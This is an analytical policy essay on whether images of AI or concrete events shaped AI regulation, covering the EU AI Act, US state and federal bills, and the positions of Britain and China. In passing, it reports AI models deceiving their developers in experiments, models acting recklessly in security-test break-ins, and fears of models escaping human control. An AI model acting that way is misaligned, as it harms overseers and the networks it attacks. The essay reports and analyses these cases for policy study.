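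Lobbying intensified at the same time. Members of Parliament registered 67 meetings about AI in March 2023, the busiest month. Of the 277 meetings they had registered by mid-October, 185 were with companies and trade associations.

In June, Parliament adopted a milder version by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*. This version introduced the category of foundation models, a term from a Stanford University paper for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Providers of these models would have to address foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy, though the models would not automatically count as high-risk. Providers of generative models such as ChatGPT would also have to disclose that AI had produced the content and summarise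 the copyrighted material used in training.

Corporate Europe Observatory credits the companies with the retreat from high-risk status. The timing is consistent with this, but the conservative member Axel Voss had also made the reasonable objection that the first proposal would cover many activities that were "not risky at all".

Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's main drafter at the Commission, later blamed ChatGPT for "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios", Silicon Continent reported. The time pressure explains Parliament's position better than the apocalyptic scenarios do. The Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause in AI development appeared in late March, after Benifei and Tudorache had made their proposal. In September, three months after Parliament voted, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen warned that AI might extinguish humanity. Both warnings could still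 have influenced the final negotiations.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Verfassungsblog (2023) attributed their position to pressure from Aleph Alpha and Mistral, two European companies that build such models. The three governments mostly lost. Agence Europe reported that negotiators settled the issue in the first 22 hours of the December talks and that Parliament's approach prevailed. The codes remained as a way for companies to comply with binding rules.

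Lobbyists did better on the details. Google had asked for rules covering only the most capable models in high-risk uses, and the compromise applied its strictest duties only to the most capable models, but regardless of use. Microsoft had wanted to report on energy efficiency instead of environmental impact, and the compromise included energy efficiency reporting. Both companies also opposed disclosing copyrighted training material, but providers must now publish a summary of what they trained on.

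The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of that total multiplies six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the threshold. If the number of tokens doubles, the total rises to 1.2 × 10²⁵ and the provider must evaluate the model, test it against deliberate attacks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

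The threshold is a crude measure, because a developer with better methods can build a model that falls below it but is as capable as one above it. But it does not depend on whether a model thinks. The law comes closest to AI's popular image in its preamble, which mentions loss of control and models that copy themselves among the possible risks but imposes no duties.

The Act would probably have covered general-purpose AI even without ChatGPT, since the Council had already agreed to do so. But Parliament might not have written the duties directly into the law, and France, Germany and Italy might have got their way.

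The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Both dates followed the Act's timetable, so new enthusiasm or fear isn't needed to explain them. Nearly a thousand participants helped draft a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show compliance. Uuk reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

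### How officials talked about AI

In *Post-GPT Policy*, Kajava, Öhman and colleagues (2025) examined how talk of risk shifted in EU policy documents and media articles around the rise of ChatGPT and the introduction of the AI Act. Using automated text analysis and qualitative content analysis, they found an emphasis on cybersecurity, unequal access to computing power across regions, education about AI, and the consequences of risks occurring at scale.

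These are mostly practical worries. The worry about scale also fits the technical case for regulating general-purpose models, since a fault in one model can spread to every product that uses it. We can't tell from the study how much ChatGPT alone changed the language, because the Act was being negotiated in the same period.

The European Parliament's narratives about AI hardly changed after ChatGPT, according to a study by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer that CAIS summarises in *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In *Contrasting AI Narratives in Parliaments*, Goldmann analysed 18 European Parliament documents from 2020 to 2024 and found that "stories of control" predominated, in which AI raises problems that good policy can manage. These stories are nearly the opposite of technological determinism. They are also compatible with Kajava and colleagues' findings,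 because legislators can add new dangers to a story and still conclude that policy can manage them. However, official documents may understate alarm, since a parliament passing a law has to present the problem as one that a law can solve.

In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (Internet Policy Review, 2026), Oleart and Flores Moleón also found continuity but viewed it much less favourably. They compared the 2019 ethics guidelines of a Commission expert group, the 2024 Act and the 2025 code of practice. They coded each text for features such as the future it promised, who was responsible for AI, and whether it presented AI as a problem or a solution.

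All three texts presented AI as broadly beneficial once someone managed its risks, but the later ones were narrower. The 2019 guidelines covered social and environmental well-being and warned that no ethics code could replace ethical reasoning. The 2025 code focused on model reports, evaluations and acceptable levels of risk. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025), a separate computer analysis, similarly reports that attention to the environment and the future of work declined in EU policy texts after the Act.

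Oleart and Flores Moleón call this outlook "technosolutionism", the treatment of social problems as technical ones, and trace it to Silicon Valley. Their comparison is better evidence that the narrowing happened than that it came from Silicon Valley. A code that tells companies how to meet a legal duty will naturally focus on documents and tests, and a resemblance between Brussels and Silicon Valley doesn't show who influenced whom. They also say that the Act never acknowledges AI's environmental impact, but it requires providers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption.

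Still, they identified an image of AI as a source of growth that Europe must not miss. This image has little to do with thinking machines, and it was already present in 2019, so ChatGPT can't have created it.

### Counting corporate capture

Companies have an interest in promoting that image. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms through which companies influence regulation, including lobbying, political donations, hyping technologies and hiring former officials. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

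They drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection that experts had assembled on capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the final AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. Two researchers read each article separately. At first they recorded exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, overlapped partly in 44 and agreed on none in 35. They then settled their differences by discussion, so the total of 249 depends heavily on those discussions.

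A count like this shows which tactics journalists report, but not how often companies use them. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the experts' articles but only 3 per cent of the Reuters sample. Lobbying was common, with hundreds of meetings in Parliament in 2023 alone, but journalists seldom report private meetings. Some of the mechanisms, such as disregarding existing laws, can also occur without any attempt to change the law.

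The count also cannot show that any tactic worked. Birhane and colleagues say so, and one of the researchers repeated the caution in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, but added that the findings seemed to hint at an effect. To demonstrate an effect, they would need to trace a company's request to a change in a draft and show that legislators would not have made the change anyway.

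The arguments they recorded were surprisingly ordinary. The two most common, which a chemical company could also make, were that regulation stifles innovation (16 of the 100 articles) and that it creates red tape (15). The argument that nations are in an "AI race" depends more on AI's image, because it assumes that falling behind would be uniquely damaging.

### Whether hype loosened the rules

Officials who believe that AI is about to transform everything may want to regulate it less. In May 2025 von der Leyen told a conference on the EU budget that when the current budget was negotiated, people had expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050. She said they now expected it in 2026.

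According to Shrishak and Birhane's *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025), more than 200 scientists and scholars signed a letter asking her to retract such claims. They objected that she had offered no evidence and was echoing technology executives, whose claims were "manifestly bound with their financial imperatives". Shrishak and Birhane also criticised Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, for saying that machines now surpass humans in "what previously made us unique: our intelligence".

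The forecast has held up better than its critics expected. "Approach human reasoning" is too vague to score exactly, but AI solved a Millennium Prize problem decades before the typical AI researcher had expected. On hard mathematics, at least, the executives were more accurate than the researchers. AI's progress was uneven, though, as the chatbots' mistakes about voting showed. Von der Leyen should still have presented her evidence, because the public can't judge an official forecast that relies on claims from people with a commercial interest in AI.

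Von der Leyen used the statement to argue for a more flexible budget, not for weaker regulation, so it may not have loosened any rules. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the Commission proposed in November 2025, is a better candidate for a case where AI's image influenced regulation. *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation* (Ruschemeier, 2026) argues that the package reflects an "innovation narrative", which equates AI with innovation and treats regulation as only an obstacle.

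Ruschemeier's best example is a proposed exception to data protection law that would let companies use sensitive personal data to develop and operate AI. The exception might cover a system for making deepfakes, but it would not cover conventional software for life-saving medical research. Favouring AI over other software is hard to justify unless AI is special, so the exception comes close to depending on AI's image. But companies had a commercial reason to want the data whatever anyone believed about AI.

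A more mundane explanation for the delay to the Act's high-risk rules is that the bodies responsible for writing the technical standards missed their August 2025 deadline. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following those standards. The amendment to the AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Ruschemeier accepts that geopolitics, new political majorities and economic trends also contributed. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi had already complained that EU technology rules burdened business.

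Member states did not accept everything the Commission wanted either. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* describes a draft that added restrictions and gave the Commission and companies using AI less flexibility.

The delay also left the rules for frontier AI on schedule. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, while the rules for AI in areas such as hiring were postponed. Someone who thinks AI will transform society might support both decisions, the first to control the most powerful models and the second to speed up everyday uses. The outcome is therefore consistent with AI's image having shaped the law, but missing standards and economic worries are enough to explain the delay.

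### Visible harms

The same amendment added a ban on "nudification" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. This ban has little to do with AI's mystique. In the winter of 2025–26, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real women and of children. By April 2026, new prohibitions were among five topics on which the Council's negotiators wanted more flexibility (Council of the EU, 2026).

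According to the European Commission, the ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, began to apply on 2 December. Its supporters could see what the software did to people, so they did not need to believe that it was intelligent or would ever become so.

An event, the break-ins during Anthropic's and OpenAI's security tests, also explains the Commission's next move. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. According to The Next Web, the Commission had asked them by mid-October how they contained and tested their models.

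Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers such tests. The Act regulates products that companies put on the EU market and, as Gstrein and colleagues explain, exempts models used purely for research, development or prototyping. The Council's position of December 2022 already contained a research exemption. Legislators largely left out the laboratory, which would have been the obvious place to regulate if they had been preoccupied with a machine escaping from its makers. The Commission may find it especially hard to apply the Act to the unreleased model that took part in the Hugging Face attack.

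## Whether image or events drove law in the United States, Britain and China

In *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (2026), the legal scholar Claire Boine argues that stories about AI are "central drivers" of the laws on it. Boine counts both popular metaphors and experts' assumptions as stories, and thinks they determine which laws seem reasonable. The essay's two cases are the EU's AI Act and the rivalry between the United States and China.

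### From a board game to chip factories

The first case begins with AlphaGo, which in May 2017 beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked Go player, in a match in China that the authorities forbade the media to cover live. Two months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957, and *Wired* was soon writing about an AI cold war. In 2021 a commission that Congress had created warned that the United States depended on chips from Taiwan. Congress then approved $52 billion in subsidies for American chip factories and up to $2 billion a year in military aid for Taiwan.

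The evidence for this chain is mostly the order of events and what a few participants said about them. A national plan probably takes longer than two months to write, though the Chinese government could have started after AlphaGo's first famous victory in 2016. Boine notes that many countries were publishing AI strategies at the time, starting with Canada. Legislators also had good reasons to vote for the chip subsidies that had nothing to do with AlphaGo, since Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and the pandemic had caused a shortage. The cold-war story better explains why Americans reacted so strongly to China's plan and not to Canada's, but China's status as a military rival could also explain that.

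Boine argues that the AI Act combines two views of AI. The rules on hiring, credit and policing reflect scandals about biased algorithms, while the rules for the most capable models reflect AI safety researchers' belief that more computation makes AI more capable and more dangerous. Boine says ChatGPT surprised legislators, who then turned to those researchers. But the Council had begun drafting rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT existed.

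Some evidence also supported the belief about computation. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that a language model's prediction error falls predictably as developers use more computation. They estimated that each tenfold increase in computation cuts the error by about 11 per cent. It was a matter of judgement whether lower error meant greater ability, and whether greater ability meant greater danger.

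Boine is most persuasive about what the two pictures left out. A chatbot that acts as a friend or lover can harm a vulnerable teenager, but it may need too little computation to count as a general-purpose model, and companionship is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. An image can thus affect a law by drawing legislators' attention away from some harms, although that is even harder to prove than its effect on a clause they wrote.

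### Whether talk of catastrophe helps the companies

Some critics think that AI companies deliberately draw attention away from current harms. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares them with the cigarette companies whose executives met in New York in 1953 and decided to respond to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives talk about future disasters to make discrimination and deepfakes seem minor, and to make it seem that only their companies can control what they have built. He points out that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium in 2023 and then did not observe it. He has no evidence of a plot, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked.

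In *The AI distraction machine*, Geoff Mulgan (2026), a former adviser to the British prime minister Tony Blair, accuses the AI industry of using seven tactics, including "amplify" (talking about human extinction), "mystify" (presenting AI as magical) and "feint" (calling for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private). He says about 3,500 lobbyists work on AI in Washington and the industry's federal lobbying budget for the first half of 2026 was more than $40 million.

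These figures show that companies try to influence the law, but not that they do it by talking about catastrophe. The study of corporate capture that counted companies' tactics in news articles had the same limitation. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks, which would be odd if they wanted such laws to replace others. Mulgan could reply that companies support regulation in public as a feint and oppose it in private, but then he would be counting both support and opposition as evidence for his theory.

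Kayser-Bril claims that talk of catastrophe displaced action on present harms. He cites Ursula von der Leyen's warning about extinction in a September 2023 speech that also praised voluntary American rules. Three months later, EU negotiators agreed on binding duties for general-purpose models and kept the older rules on hiring, credit and policing. If her warning affected that agreement, it probably added rules. Two years passed before the Commission proposed to delay the older rules.

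The tobacco comparison has another weakness. Cigarette companies denied what independent scientists had found, whereas independent testers have confirmed some of what AI companies say about danger. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no product to sell, found that two OpenAI models could break into its hardest test network without help. That test measured hacking, though, and nobody has measured the probability of extinction. Boine adds that most of OpenAI's early staff joined because they believed in its mission of building AI as competent as humans at all tasks. They may have been sincere, but they could still profit from that belief.

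Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, worries by contrast that fear will produce rushed regulation. He thinks existing laws, with some changes, are enough, because AI is a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and defence, and "there is no 'one' AI." He claims support from Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Joe Biden. Khan wrote that AI companies have no exemption from existing laws, but she also said that officials "can and must pursue any new efforts" alongside enforcing them. Regulating each use separately would also leave the same gap for general-purpose models as the EU's 2021 proposal did.

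### Three state laws

The first binding American laws on frontier AI came from the states. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) sets out the main duties in California and New York, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) covers Illinois.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
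| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |

SB 53 followed SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models without enough evidence about actual risks. He asked a group of experts for advice, and in 2025 they recommended disclosure, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, based SB 53 on those recommendations and presented it as a way to reduce risk without holding back innovation.

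SB 53 nevertheless includes a dramatic picture of AI. Its findings mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that evades its developer's control is one of the possible causes. No such catastrophe had happened when the law passed, so legislators were relying on forecasts, supported by experiments in which models had deceived their developers.

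However, a sceptic could support the same duties. A company that has no serious incidents has nothing to report, and if the forecasts are wrong, the published frameworks and reports will help to show it. The law covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These limits are easy to check but don't measure what a model can do.

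The image may have done more harm in how the law defines an incident. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and deception counts only if a model deceives its developer to defeat controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 injured nobody, as far as is known, and the company found no attempt at concealment, so they probably fell outside the definition. Legislators had prepared for a disaster or a deceptive model, but the first serious cases involved models that acted recklessly and a badly configured test.

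New York's law relied less on fear of catastrophe after it was amended. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so regulators would have had to judge how dangerous a model was. Governor Kathy Hochul secured amendments that dropped this ban and brought the act close to California's. The remaining duties mostly require companies to produce documents. Hochul presented the law as a shared standard for states to use while the federal government failed to act.

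Illinois was the first state to require independent audits. As in finance, the requirement reflects distrust of companies that check their own work, and people can support it without holding any particular view of what AI is. The governor signed the law in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face attack, but legislators had probably passed it before the attack, by the end of their spring session.

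### The alarm of September 2026

A better test of the image's power came on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had worked there for only four months and had given up his shares (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). His post had more than 100 million views within days (The News International, *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent.

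The line that spread was about developers' beliefs rather than a new test or accident, so if Congress had quickly passed a law, AI's image could well have been the cause. Events would still have played some part, because the summer's break-ins had made such warnings easier to believe.

Chivers (2026) covered the story the next day in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, and *Time* followed with a cover story, Perrigo's *The AI Tipping Point* (2026). Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that AI shares fell worldwide on 14 September after leaders of some of the largest companies called for slower development.

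Dozens of members of Congress called for action. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran promoted a bill requiring a "kill switch" in powerful models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, similar to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons (Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*). The proposed ban relies heavily on an image of AI as a bomb, since nobody has built the software it would prohibit.

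The bill with the best prospects built on work that predated the alarm, a bill that Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the new bill within a week. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft placed a duty of care on companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would have overridden state AI laws.

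The bill stalled within three weeks. Senator Ted Cruz, whose committee would have had to approve it, said that the parties had not agreed on a text. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the committee would not act before the November election. The News International had prematurely credited Coxon's post with uniting three senators behind the bill.

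Practical obstacles explain much of this. When the alarm began, the House had about a week of work left before the election, and many Democrats preferred to wait until they might control Congress. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also described strong opposition from Republican leaders. Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". House Speaker Mike Johnson thought that companies could regulate themselves and that the country would lose its lead over China under a moratorium.

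Johnson responded to one image of AI with another, that of a race, which Boine traces back to AlphaGo. Talk of extinction may have put some legislators off. A senior Democrat told Solender that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility.

### What the White House did

The president acted faster than Congress. On 29 September, he signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the order applies to federal agencies' official documents and communications. This is the clearest case of an image changing a rule, since Trump had said the old name did not do the technology justice. But the order imposed no safety duties.

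Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at about the same time, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vice President JD Vance praised working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By December the force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

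The September alarm probably hastened these steps. A week after Coxon's post, Johnson said that he and Trump were summoning AI company leaders to the White House. But the administration had changed course earlier. In June an executive order had asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, a shift that Cameron (2026) called drastic in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance on the tech*. Two months before that order, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat a simulated company network at the AI Security Institute. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the order was a response to what models could do. Trump has dismissed the fear of extinction as a hoax but still wants to inspect the models.

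### Anthropic's draft and its rivals

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reported that safety advocates thought the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

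This gives Mulgan some support. Anthropic's own staff had warned of extinction, yet the company proposed a standard of proof that a government might not be able to meet until it was too late. But if Anthropic had wanted only to distract, it would have had little reason to propose that a court could block its products at all. It may have wanted a federal law it could accept before Congress wrote a stricter one.

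Stricter bills soon followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were under consideration in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- **FRONTIER**, a revised version of a bill from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
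- **MONITOR**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- **SAFE**, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator limit how fast a model's capabilities grow.

SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm other people. The summer's break-ins are an obvious reason for that rule, whatever one thinks of AI's future. The limit on growth, by contrast, makes most sense if AI might improve itself faster than people can supervise, which outsiders cannot yet check. If Congress passed it, the limit would be the best American example of a duty based on an expectation about AI instead of an observed harm. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is slow for a bill meant to prevent a runaway process.

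### Britain and China

Governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Like the biologists at Asilomar, they discussed a hazard before anyone had seen it do serious damage, but they agreed on no binding precautions. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, launched the institute that became the AI Security Institute and said Britain would not rush to regulate. Mulgan calls the summit a prime example of distraction. Yet fear of catastrophe produced an institute whose tests now provide some of the best public evidence on frontier models, including evidence for checking some of the claims behind that fear.

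In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might be near a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. He wants other countries to join a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. A parliamentary committee had asked for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). He therefore used one of the most alarming pictures of AI to argue for an international agreement, which does not yet exist, ahead of a domestic law.

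Legislators' lack of expertise may be part of the difficulty. Rusbridger (2026), in *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, argues that they know too little to question AI companies, much as they knew too little about the financial products behind the 2008 crash. As evidence, he asked ChatGPT how many of Britain's 650 members of Parliament were qualified to question the companies, and it named one. That is a poor way to count experts, but he is right that legislators who cannot assess a model themselves have to rely on someone else's description of it.

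*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026), an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

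On 3 November, China's planning agency had said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for an AI system's whole life cycle (ifeng, *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, November 2026). The essay may therefore have explained a decision that leaders had already made. By 2023 China had also passed binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and chatbots, largely to control information, so its government did not need a fear of human extinction to regulate AI.

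### How often an image changed a rule

Of the measures adopted in these three countries, only Trump's renaming order can be traced to an image with much confidence, and that order changed only a word. Images probably helped shape SB 53's list of catastrophes and bring about the AI Security Institute, but test results, expert advice and political bargaining also contributed. It is even harder to show that an image prevented a law, because the same legislators were also facing an election and had reason to please the president.

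The images of AI had differing effects on policy. Fear of catastrophe mostly led people to propose stricter rules, which counts against the charge that talk of catastrophe reliably protects companies. The idea of a race with China gave Johnson a reason to reject a moratorium, but it also helped to justify strict American controls on chip exports. In September 2026 newspapers covered the fear of catastrophe heavily, yet opponents of new federal law still won. The stronger bills of December appeared after voters had given Democrats control of the next Congress, so the election may explain them as much as any image of AI does.
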